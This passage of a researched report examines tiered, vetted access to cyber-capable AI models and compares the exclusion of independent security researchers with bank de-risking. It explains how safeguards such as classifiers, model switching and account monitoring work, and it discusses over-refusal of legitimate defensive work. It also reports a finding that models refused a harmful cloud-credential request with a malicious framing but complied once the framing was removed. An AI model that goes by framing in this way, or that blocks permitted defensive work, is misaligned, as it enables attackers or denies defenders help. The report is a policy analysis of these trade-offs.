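# Tiered Access to Cyber-Capable AI Models and the Exclusion of Legitimate Security Researchers

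## How tiered access to cyber-capable models works

The newest AI models from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google can find previously unnoticed flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break into systems. The three companies now reserve the strongest of these abilities for customers they have vetted, and pass everyone else's requests through automatic filters. Under this system, called tiered access, the abilities a user can access depend on who they are and what they have shown about themselves. The gate is the set of eligibility rules, identity checks and filters that determines what each user may do.

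In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that, by OpenAI's count, researchers had used it to produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. Finding and proving flaws is a dual-use capability, because defenders can use the results to repair the kernel and attackers can use them to take over machines.

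Access controls meant to stop attackers also block legitimate users. A false positive is a legitimate request, user or customer wrongly treated as dangerous. Two groups, independent researchers and smaller defenders, have little evidence to show that they are legitimate. Independent researchers look for security flaws without an employer's backing. They include volunteer maintainers of free software and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for each flaw they report. Smaller defenders are organisations such as clinics, charities and small software firms, which must protect their systems with little money or security staff.

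### One request, two possible senders

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw in a common web server. The next morning, someone gives an AI model a server's version number and asks for a short script to test whether an outsider could use the flaw to read customer files.

The administrator of a clinic's booking site might ask a model for a script that proves a known flaw makes the server's files readable. She has a long list of flaws and little time, and she can use the result to decide whether to take the site offline today or wait for the weekend. A bug bounty hunter might send the same request because the company wants proof before it pays. A thief who has found the clinic's server could also send it, word for word, and the script would work just as well for him because it has to read the files to prove they are readable.

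Even milder requests can come from either defenders or attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. The text alone can't establish who owns the system, whether the owner agreed to the test, or what the sender will do next, so the companies began to look at the sender as well as the request.

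In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separated "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, from "high-risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools. Anthropic blocked both by default, and vetting could lift only the blocks on dual use. The debate over tiered access is mostly about these dual-use requests.

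### What a request passes through

OpenAI described its layered safeguards before it had any vetting programme. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argued that security touches almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone. The layers overlap, and any of them can block a request.

One layer is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to decline requests that would clearly help an attack. The user then gets a refusal in the model's own words, as an ordinary reply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes several of these refusals. When asked for a tool that bypasses Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts the browser's cookies, GPT-5.6 Sol began its answer with "I can't provide code to bypass macOS Keychain authorization".

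OpenAI also measured how much of the obstacle comes from a model's training. It wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general model, completed 1.5% of them. The same model with its outer filters lifted for vetted users completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model. OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, so the figures do not describe everyday defensive work. On these cases, lifting the filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so a company that wants vetted users to do such work has to give them a different model.

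A cyber classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests to a model and the model's answers, and blocks those that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic relies heavily on such classifiers. In June 2026 the company released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners, with fewer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin to let fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected users to find this frustrating, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

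Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens when a request is blocked in its apps. The user sees a notice rather than a refusal, and an older, weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers the request. A label shows which model replied. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the same block because the blocked request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead, and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the second attempt can also fail.

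Two details matter more to working defenders than to casual users. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a folder that happens to contain exploit code can trigger a block. When software calls the model directly instead of through the app, no switch happens unless the developer has set one up. The call counts as successful and returns a stop reason, which an unattended script could easily miss. Anthropic does not charge for cyber requests that it blocks before any output, but it does charge for such blocks in biology and some other fields, where it reports its lowest false-positive rates.

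The newer Opus models have a narrower filter. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, anyone can still use them to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but the conversation may switch to Opus 4.8 when a user asks for an exploit, a penetration test (a trial break-in) or a scan of a compiled program.

Account-level monitoring covers a longer period than a single exchange. In 2025, OpenAI described automated and human reviewers who weigh how severe suspicious activity is and whether it recurs. They may block output, send prompts to a less capable model or take action against the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model can refuse more dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. To those users, the model would appear to decline more often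 than it does for their colleagues. Anthropic reviews past use for patterns of misuse and feeds what it calls account trust signals into its classifiers.

A user's tier changes how strict the other layers are, but approval alone may not change anything. OpenAI leaves the looser setting off by default, and an organisation's administrator has to enable it before a user can turn it on. Anthropic's business customers must likewise assign the access to particular staff. An approved researcher can therefore meet the same refusals as before if these steps haven't been completed. Both companies also warn that some safeguards still apply after access is set up correctly. OpenAI asks people whose clearly defensive work it has blocked to send its support staff the exact message and the time.

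### How the programmes arose

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would try tiered access. Its models' score on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened on 5 February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. It based access to looser safeguards on users' identity and trustworthiness, and offered more permissive models by invitation only. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations. The list was weighted heavily toward large banks and security vendors, though OpenAI also gave grants to smaller specialist firms.

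Anthropic offered two routes to access that spring. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April, it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations that secure critical software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the first group had about 50 members, including Microsoft and Nvidia, and that the June expansion added power, water and healthcare companies. Everyone else could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covered the less capable Opus and Sonnet models at a single level of access. Its original application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, was addressed to people who were already running into blocks, and offered them relief from the filter rather than a stronger model.

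Complaints about those filters had grown by August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. On 10 August OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. The Blue tier removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work, and the Red tier added access to the specially trained cyber models.

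Four days later the Chinese company Z.ai temporarily restricted access to GLM-5.3, its new open-weight model. Anyone can download the files of a published open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, so the restriction could only delay open access.

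Google moved from a small pilot to a standing programme over the same summer. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved a cyber version of its lightweight Gemini Flash model for governments and trusted partners. Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Shao reported that by November Google was also offering vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

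Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers on 6 October and included Mythos models in all of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved into the highest tier without a new application, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. GPT-6 Cyber followed a month later and required separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

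### The tiers in December 2026

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the current rules for Claude, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes those for Google's models. "Red teaming" in the table means staging an attack on an organisation, with its consent, to test its defences.

| Tier | What it allows | May individuals apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking of patches; fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Yes, from age 18 |
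| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests and vulnerability research; fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6 Cyber | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced vulnerability research and exploit development | No; Red organisations with separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | No |
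| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure; the most severe techniques | No |
| Google DeepMind: Fairwind | Authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis | No |
| Axios on Z.ai: GLM-5.3 before its public release (August) | Use in controlled environments | Selected partners only |

Individuals can therefore enter the lowest tier at two companies after verifying their identity and describing their work, but they cannot apply for a higher tier. OpenAI says that a few individuals have Red access as exceptions, but there is no form for requesting an exception.

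The two open tiers, Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Blue, limit users differently. Anthropic lets an individual with Defense Access use its newest Mythos model and limits access by task. Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability, but developing an exploit falls under Red Team Access, so the clinic administrator's script is close to the limit. OpenAI limits access by model as well as by task. On GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model, Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public. On GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, they get fewer refusals only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, so an employee of such an organisation and an independent researcher with the same Blue status can get different answers to the same request. Shao reported in November that OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra to more individual researchers through Blue, but under the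 general rule in OpenAI's help pages, those researchers still get the standard safeguards.

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require a login method that resists phishing even for Defense Access, and will no longer accept long-lived access keys for it.

### Why the companies vet

OpenAI gives two reasons for tiering access. The first is that requests are ambiguous, so restrictions meant to prevent harm have also made good-faith work harder, and knowing who the user is lets the company relax them for some people. The second is that OpenAI expects many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available, and wants defenders to have its best tools before attackers use such models at scale. In its April statement, OpenAI described the principle as "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

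Anthropic bases its argument on the dual-use problem. The company describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work to limit what malicious users can do. It presents vetting as the way to still get the strongest tools to defenders. Google's argument is mainly about timing. Flynn writes of an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can harden their systems before attackers exploit the new capabilities, and Google gives access first to governments, operators of essential services and the makers of widely used software. Z.ai also cited defence, saying that an open world needs "an open shield", and accompanied its delay with an offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

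These reasons call for restricting access for different lengths of time. If the problem is that a request does not reveal its sender, it will last as long as people send such requests, so a company needs a permanent and fair way to tell users apart. A head start ends when the capability spreads, and it helps only those who had access before then. Maintainers who could not get access then face the same attackers as everyone else, without having benefited from the delay.

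## What happened when banks had to screen their customers

The AI companies' vetting programmes are less than a year old, so it is too early to know whom they will exclude in the long run. Banks have a much longer record, because US law has required them to watch for criminals among their customers since the 1970s. In the 2010s many banks stopped serving remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings home, and made it harder for charities to move money into dangerous countries. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank closes or refuses accounts for a whole class of customers instead of judging each one's risk.

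### What the rules ask of a bank

*Bank Secrecy Act*, a December 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a bank's duties. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for a person, date of birth, and take reasonable steps to verify them. This is the start of a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is before or during service. The bank must also learn what the account is for and monitor it for payments that don't fit that purpose. It reports cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, along with any transaction of $5,000 or more that it has reason to suspect. Customers who seem riskier get closer and more frequent reviews.

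None of this requires a bank to turn away a risky customer. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), an earlier report on banks near the Mexican border, notes that regulators generally don't tell banks which accounts to open or close. A bank may keep a customer it has reported as suspicious. But examiners check the quality of a bank's monitoring every 12 to 18 months, and the monitoring is slow work. Some border banks sent staff to Mexico to confirm that customers' businesses were legitimate. Staff also had to investigate software alerts by hand, and the alerts were often false.

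A remittance firm is harder for a bank to monitor than a shop because the bank sees the firm's transfers but knows little about the people who send and receive the money.

### Why a bank drops honest customers

Suppose a remittance firm's account earns a bank $20,000 a year and costs $15,000 to monitor. Suppose one such firm in 10,000 moves criminal money undetected by the bank each year, and the authorities fine the bank $1 billion for it. Averaged over all such firms, the fines cost $100,000 per account. The bank can therefore expect to lose $95,000 a year on a customer who is almost certainly honest.

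The general form is R − C − p × L, where R is the yearly revenue, C is the cost of monitoring, p is the chance of missing a criminal and L is the resulting loss. The numbers here are invented, but a fine of that size is realistic. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay more than $1.9 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls and breaches of sanctions.

The bank could keep the honest firms if it could identify the dishonest one, but it has only $5,000 a year per account to spend on checking. Even a free check would have to cut the chance of missing a criminal twentyfold for the account to break even. If the check cost $3,000, it would have to cut the chance fiftyfold, to one in 500,000. A bank that can't get a check that accurate at that price will judge the firms by their average risk and drop them all. Once it closes the last of these accounts, it also saves the salaries of the staff who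 understood them.

The calculation probably overstates the danger from any single account. Authorities tend to fine a bank for years of poor controls, and one more customer adds little to that. But a banker who can't tell which lapse will start an investigation may still reason this way. One banker told GAO that his bank could have built a large business in a border town, but it stayed out because the penalties for any deficiency there might have been high enough to close the bank.

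### The same sum for an AI company

An AI company faces a smaller version of this choice when a lone researcher asks for its stronger cyber tools. Say the researcher pays $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, and the company spends $300 reviewing the application and any later alerts. If misuse has a 0.01% chance each year of costing the company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, the expected loss is $5,000. The company then loses an average of $2,900 a year on the researcher.

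| | Bank and remittance firm | AI company and researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20,000 | $2,400 |
| Monitoring or review | $15,000 | $300 |
| Expected loss from a missed criminal | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | −$95,000 | −$2,900 |
| Result if monitoring were free | −$80,000 | −$2,600 |
| Chance at which the account breaks even | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Size of loss at which it breaks even | $50 million | $21 million |
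| Revenue at which it breaks even | $115,000 | $5,300 |

Lower monitoring costs would not make either customer worth serving. The bank's customer would be worth serving only if the fine fell to a twentieth of its size or the law protected banks that had done the prescribed checks. With full protection, the account would earn the bank $5,000 a year.

It is much easier to make the researcher a profitable customer. An extra check that costs $500 and cuts the chance of misuse to one in 50,000 leaves the company $600 ahead. A limit on what the account can do, such as a tier that allows only some dual-use work, has the same result if it costs nothing to run and cuts the worst loss to $15 million.

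Both sums also leave out the customer's benefit to others. If the researcher's reports prevent $10,000 of damage a year at other firms, the public gains from the access even after bearing the whole expected loss. The company would still be $2,900 short. A bank is in the same position with a charity that helps refugees, because the refugees are not the bank's customers.

### Who lost their accounts

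The best-known figures on remittance firms come from the World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015). Between May and August 2015, the World Bank conducted an online survey of governments, banks and remittance firms in the G20 countries. It received answers from 13 of 19 governments, 82 of 501 remittance firms (16.4%) and 25 of 3,000 banks (0.8%).

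The share of firms reporting that a bank had closed at least one of their accounts rose from 28% for 2010 to 54% for 2014. Of the 45 firms that lost an account in 2014, 16 could not open a new one that year. By the time of the survey, 28% of firms had no bank access, and 45% had agents without bank access. Agents are the grocers and petrol stations that take in and pay out the cash, often in places with no bank. Of the 23 firms without access, six could no longer operate regularly. The others sent money through rival firms, carried cash or used personal bank accounts.

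Firms that had lost accounts had more reason to respond, so these shares may well be too high for the whole industry. But the global companies also responded, and in some countries the respondents held more than half the market. The World Bank treated the banks' answers as statistically invalid and used them only as a hint.

Nine of the 15 largest firms lost accounts in 2014, compared with 19 of the 37 smallest. These numbers are too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign that size or spending on compliance protected a firm. 78% of firms reported no sanctions, and neither the firms nor the banks listed violations among the five main reasons for closures.

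For *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), GAO interviewed 12 firms that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia, and all 12 reported that they or their agents had lost bank accounts over the previous ten years. Nine used couriers or armoured trucks to move cash. For one firm serving Haiti, the monthly cost of getting money from its agents to its main account had risen from about $15,000 to $90,000.

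The families receiving the money seem to have lost less than one might fear. Treasury officials told GAO that they saw no fall in remittance volume, and people who sent money to the four countries reported few serious problems. Most of the firms had absorbed the extra cost. The World Bank also found no clear link between closures and prices, although sending money to Somalia had become more expensive. The harm to law enforcement was less visible. Treasury's data did not separate remittances sent through banks from those sent as cash, so Treasury could not tell how much money had moved to channels that are harder to trace.

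#### Charities

The main source on charities is Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), a survey of US nonprofits that work abroad. It drew more than 300 responses from a sample designed to represent all such organisations. Two-thirds had problems with financial services. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that 37% had seen transfers delayed and 33% had seen fees rise, while banks had refused to open accounts for 10% and closed the accounts of 6%.

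So the typical charity kept its bank but had some trouble using it. The two-thirds figure covers everything from one late transfer to the loss of an account, and only 15% had problems constantly or regularly, according to Business Recorder. Smaller organisations were more likely to have problems, which was not true of remittance firms. The Charity & Security Network campaigns on this issue, but GAO found similar problems in its own interviews. In 2018, 15 of the 18 nonprofits it spoke to that delivered US government aid reported banking problems over the previous five years.

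Banking difficulties can still stop a project. GAO reported that a nonprofit funding schooling in Sudanese refugee camps said banks had rejected all its transfers to Sudan for six years. Eckert (2018), who led the research for the 2017 survey, told US legislators that other countries follow US policy because so much of the world's money moves in dollars.

#### Banks that lost their banks

Banks also do this to each other. To send money to a country where it has no branch, a bank uses an account at another bank, called a correspondent. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, drew on another World Bank survey in its *Report to the G20 on actions taken* (2015). Almost half of the emerging and developing economies surveyed had seen a decline in correspondent services, with the Caribbean among the worst affected. When asked who suffered most, 69%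 of the banking authorities named remittance companies, 44% named small and medium-sized domestic banks, and 26% named small and medium-sized exporters, according to the World Bank.

A correspondent bank fears being fined for what its customer's customers do, so it presses the smaller bank, which then stops serving the remittance firm. Correspondents had asked four of the 25 banks in the remittance survey to stop serving such firms, and three had lost correspondent accounts because of those firms.

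Research on trade suggests that the damage reaches businesses with no connection to remittances. *Broken Relationships*, by Lea Borchert and colleagues, studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost their correspondent banks as enforcement against financial crime tightened. The exporters' foreign sales dropped and stayed down. Domestic sales made up for only part of the loss, so total revenue and employment also fell. This is firmer evidence of harm than the surveys offer, because the exporters did not cause the closures.

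#### Dahabshiil v Barclays

One account closure went to the English High Court. In May 2013, after an internal review, Barclays gave notice to Dahabshiil, one of the largest firms sending money to Somalia. IBTimes UK's *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to Keep Money Flowing to Somalia* reported that Dahabshiil was one of 250 remittance firms the bank wanted to drop because it feared it might unwittingly help finance terrorism.

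Dahabshiil sued under competition law, arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position. Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) records that on 5 November 2013 Mr Justice Henderson ordered the bank to keep the account open until trial. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* explains that he found a serious question to try, but did not decide whether Barclays had broken the law. It was unclear whether the bank could justify the closure as a proportionate way to reduce its exposure. Damages would not have been an adequate remedy, since Dahabshiil had found no comparable bank and faced serious consequences without one, whereas Barclays was unlikely to lose money by waiting. The two sides settled in 2014, before trial.

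The injunction gave Dahabshiil time to make other arrangements. A firm in its position could get an injunction only by arguing that its bank dominated the market, which a customer of a smaller bank could not have argued.

### The banks' case

Banks have good reasons for many closures. GAO sent the border survey to 406 banks across the country, with a weighted response rate of 46.5%. Of the border banks that had closed accounts over money-laundering risk, an estimated 93% cited suspicious-activity reports on those accounts, and about 80% cited customers who had not answered questions properly. One bank stopped serving used-clothing wholesalers because buyers from Mexico paid for whole pallets in cash and the bank could not tell where the cash came from. The very largest banks that supplied figures closed less than half a percent of all their accounts over money-laundering risk.

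Remittances and charities also carry real risk. Treasury officials told GAO that some Somali remittance firms had moved money to assist the terrorist group al-Shabaab. In 2017 Western Union agreed to a $586 million settlement, partly over transfers suspected of paying people smugglers. By October 2021, Treasury had sanctioned 68 nonprofits.

In the same border survey, however, an estimated 80% of border banks had limited or refused accounts for some kinds of high-risk business because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Some bankers admitted to filing suspicious-activity reports on activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. Three of the 19 border banks interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, between one and four. At a bank that does both, an honest customer can lose an account because of a report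 the bank filed to protect itself.

The most disputed question in this literature is whether banks drop customers out of fear of regulators or for profit. U.S. Treasury (2023) named profitability as the primary factor. In the World Bank survey, 13 of the 20 banks that served remittance firms earned less than 1% of their revenue from them. Yet 23 of the firms reported that their banks had told them examiners wanted banks to stop serving the whole industry. That evidence is second-hand, and a bank that is dropping a customer has an incentive to blame someone else.

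I think the invented account shows why the dispute is hard to settle. The required monitoring and the feared fine are both costs, so a banker who says the account is unprofitable and one who says the rules are too dangerous may be describing the same $95,000 loss. Asking what would bring the banks back is a better test. The five banks in the survey that did not serve remittance firms said they would return if governments supervised the firms better and issued clear guidance on managing the risk. Five banks are very few, but neither change would have raised the fees they could charge.

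### What governments tried

Governments first told banks not to de-risk, or drop customers to avoid risk. In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, called on banks to judge customers case by case. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that regulators examine how their own rules might be driving banks to drop customers. Regulators formed a working group, issued joint statements and revised the examiners' manual in 2020, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. GAO had noted earlier, however, that the group had not yet evaluated the full range of factors behind de-risking.

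Bolder proposals had drawbacks. Immunity for banks that serve remittance firms would help the account in the example most, but US agencies told GAO in 2018 that it could weaken the fight against money laundering and terrorist finance. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021) examined shared databases of customer information, which could lower costs by sparing each bank from repeating the same checks. But banks still couldn't see what happens to money after it reaches a country with weak controls. By the arithmetic above, lower monitoring costs alone would not be enough to keep the account open either.

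In a 2020 law, Congress ordered Treasury to write a strategy on de-risking, which the law defines as action to end or restrict a relationship "rather than manage the risk associated with that relationship" (quoted in Davis Polk, 2023). Treasury published the strategy, its first on the subject, in April 2023 after consulting more than three dozen organisations. Its main recommendations were more consistent supervision, training for examiners on the effects of de-risking, and longer notice of account closures where possible (Orrick, 2023).

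Lawyers disagreed about the value of Treasury's de-risking strategy. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argued that it offered nothing new and understated the government's role in driving customers out of banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps* (2023) said it explained the causes poorly but proposed steps worth taking. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* said there was reason for optimism if Treasury kept its promises.

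In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking, aimed mainly at banks that drop customers over their politics, religion or lawful line of business. It called for decisions based on each customer's objective risk and directed regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance and manuals. Banks had often cited reputational risk when closing remittance accounts, so the order removes one motive, or at least one excuse, for closing them. It changes nothing in the example, because the fine and the cost of monitoring stay the same.

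The Financial Action Task Force also changed its standards. In November 2023 it revised its recommendation on nonprofits to say that countries should apply focused and proportionate measures to those at risk of terrorist abuse and avoid disrupting the rest. In February 2025 it added proportionality to its basic rule on risk and told countries to encourage simpler checks where risk is low. These standards don't bind banks until governments put them into national rules, and a bank may decline to use simpler checks if it doubts that its examiner will accept them.

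There is little sign that the earlier efforts helped. Just Security reports that 62.5% of nonprofits faced obstacles in 2020, close to the two-thirds that did in 2017, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. It is hard to say whether the later measures have done better. Treasury officials told GAO in 2018 that the scale of closures among remittance firms was largely unknown, and without a starting count nobody can show that a policy reduced them.

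### How far the comparison holds

AI companies share the lopsided incentive. If a vetted user breaks into a hospital, the company's name will be in the news, but if an honest researcher gives up after the fifth block, the company loses a subscription and some goodwill. Anthropic openly made this trade-off when it set a wide safety margin on Fable 5. Vetting individuals also takes a long time relative to the revenue they bring in. The rules that keep them from applying for the higher tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic look a lot like de-risking, because they exclude people based on the type of customer they are. The companies might reply that an organisation has contracts, staff and something to lose, all of which lower the risk. That may be true on average, but the banks also based their argument on averages.

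AI companies have no statutory duty equivalent to the Bank Secrecy Act, so no examiner asks them every 18 months why they kept a customer. They are freer than banks to accept customers they are unsure about, and they can change their rules quickly. But the lack of a statutory duty also leaves an excluded researcher with less help. When banks dropped customers, Congress could order Treasury to study de-risking, and GAO could question the regulators, because the government had caused part of the problem and had the power to fix it.

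Authorities also set the fine that a bank includes in its calculation, and it may be far larger than the harm done by one missed launderer. With AI the reverse could be true, because an attack on a hospital network or a power grid might do much more damage than the company would ever have to pay for. There is no such oversized penalty in AI, so anyone who concludes from the banks' experience that AI companies are too cautious has to show that the danger itself is small.

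Screening customers costs AI companies less than it costs banks. A bank may have to send people across a border to look at a warehouse, and it can't automate much of that work. An AI company already runs its classifiers on every request, so screening one more user adds little cost. In the example, the researcher's account would break even if the chance of misuse fell by a little more than half, while the bank's account would need it to fall to a twentieth. If real costs are similar, a company that turns away all individuals is losing customers whom a modest extra check would make safe enough.

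Refused customers can also find alternatives. Remittance firms without a bank sent cash by courier and truck, which was expensive and dangerous. A refused researcher can use an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. This reduces the harm to the researcher if the model is good enough and the researcher can afford the hardware. It also weakens the case for refusing, because an attacker can download the same model. In both cases the gatekeeper can no longer see the activity, as Treasury found when it tried to count remittances sent as cash.

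The difference that should matter most in designing access rules is that an AI company can see more than a bank. A bank sees an amount, a date and two names, and has to guess at the purpose from the kind of customer. An AI company can read the request, the code that came with it and the answer, and can follow a piece of work over weeks. The text won't prove that the sender has permission, but it often shows whether someone is repairing a program or emptying a database. An AI company therefore has less need than a bank to judge people by the kind of customer they are.

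## Choosing which capabilities to restrict, and for how long

Before an AI company can vet users, it has to decide which of a model's capabilities require vetting. The more capabilities it restricts, the more legitimate users it affects. The company also has to decide how long each restriction should last, because a capability that only its own model has today may be available in a freely downloadable model six months later.

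### Three approaches to access

Differential access means shaping who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer can promote access, manage it or deny it by default, depending mainly on how capable the model is. Capability is only a proxy for danger, which is very hard to forecast because it also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders adopt the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a capability scale that runs from no skill through novice, practitioner and expert to a well-resourced state. The developer rates the model by its highest score in any area, so a model that writes novice-level scam emails but expert-level exploits counts as an expert.

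Promoting access suits a model with modest abilities, or one that is no more capable than models people can already download. The developer sells or publishes it openly and may pay for defenders to adopt it. Independent researchers need no permission, but the developer has little oversight of misuse.

Managed access is meant for capabilities that pose medium or higher risks, and it usually sorts users into tiers. Typically, the makers of operating systems and security products get almost all of the model's capabilities. Security researchers and start-ups can get a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the public model with its dual-use abilities filtered out. Running the tiers takes staff and slows down legitimate work, and badly designed tiers widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

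Default denial, which limits access to a handful of users, is meant for capabilities that would give a small criminal group the power of a state or uncover flaws faster than anyone could fix them. The developer can still help other defenders by running the model on their behalf, for example by reporting the flaws it finds to software makers or staging a realistic attack on a hospital that asks for one. If the developer does nothing for these defenders, they will be unprepared when a rival builds an equivalent model or someone steals this one.

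The programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are forms of managed access, though GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's Specialized Access come close to denial by default.

In a version of managed access designed for security researchers, the public model's filter blocks requests for exploits, but researchers who pass a KYC check can switch it off. They log in again each time they want the stronger features and accept closer logging of their activity. Membership of a bug bounty programme could count as evidence in the check, and the scheme could admit tens of thousands of people. It would probably also need government help, since a company that fears being sued over a researcher's exploit may not offer the feature at all. A legal safe harbour could protect both the company and the researcher if they followed agreed rules. The scheme would give individuals more access than they have now, because OpenAI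 and Anthropic reserve exploit development for organisations, with rare exceptions.

### Judging the request by its content

A company can also decide by looking at the request and ignoring who sent it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five properties:

| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest rating |
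|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer shows | Non-expert; expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for such a thing | Almost never; routinely |

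Technical complexity is a reason both to restrict a capability and to allow it, because an expert answer helps a thief who lacks the skill as well as a clinic that can't afford an expert. A company combines the properties into a policy based on how much risk it will accept. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies, from permissive to very strict.

The researchers deliberately leave out the user's stated purpose because anyone can make one up. They asked three leading models to use cloud credentials to download every file with "password" in its name, then delete the logs. They sent the request once with an openly malicious introduction and once without it. All three models refused with the introduction and complied without it. The requested action was identical, so the models were reacting to the introduction.

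The ratings can also separate requests that older schemes group together. Security teams often classify attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques. It has one entry for making a program start automatically, whether on a Windows computer or a Cisco network device. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows version as low-risk and quite common, since ordinary software does this routinely. They rate the Cisco version as riskier, rarer and harder, and people are less likely to notice an intruder on that device.

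The ratings come from experts, who sometimes disagree, and a working filter would have to produce them automatically. The method also evaluates each request separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the list that Fable 5's cyber classifiers work from. The list sorts activities into four categories, two of which Anthropic also applies to its Opus and Sonnet models.

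Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, or could do extreme harm. They include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and ways of hiding from security software. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but it blocks them for everyone.

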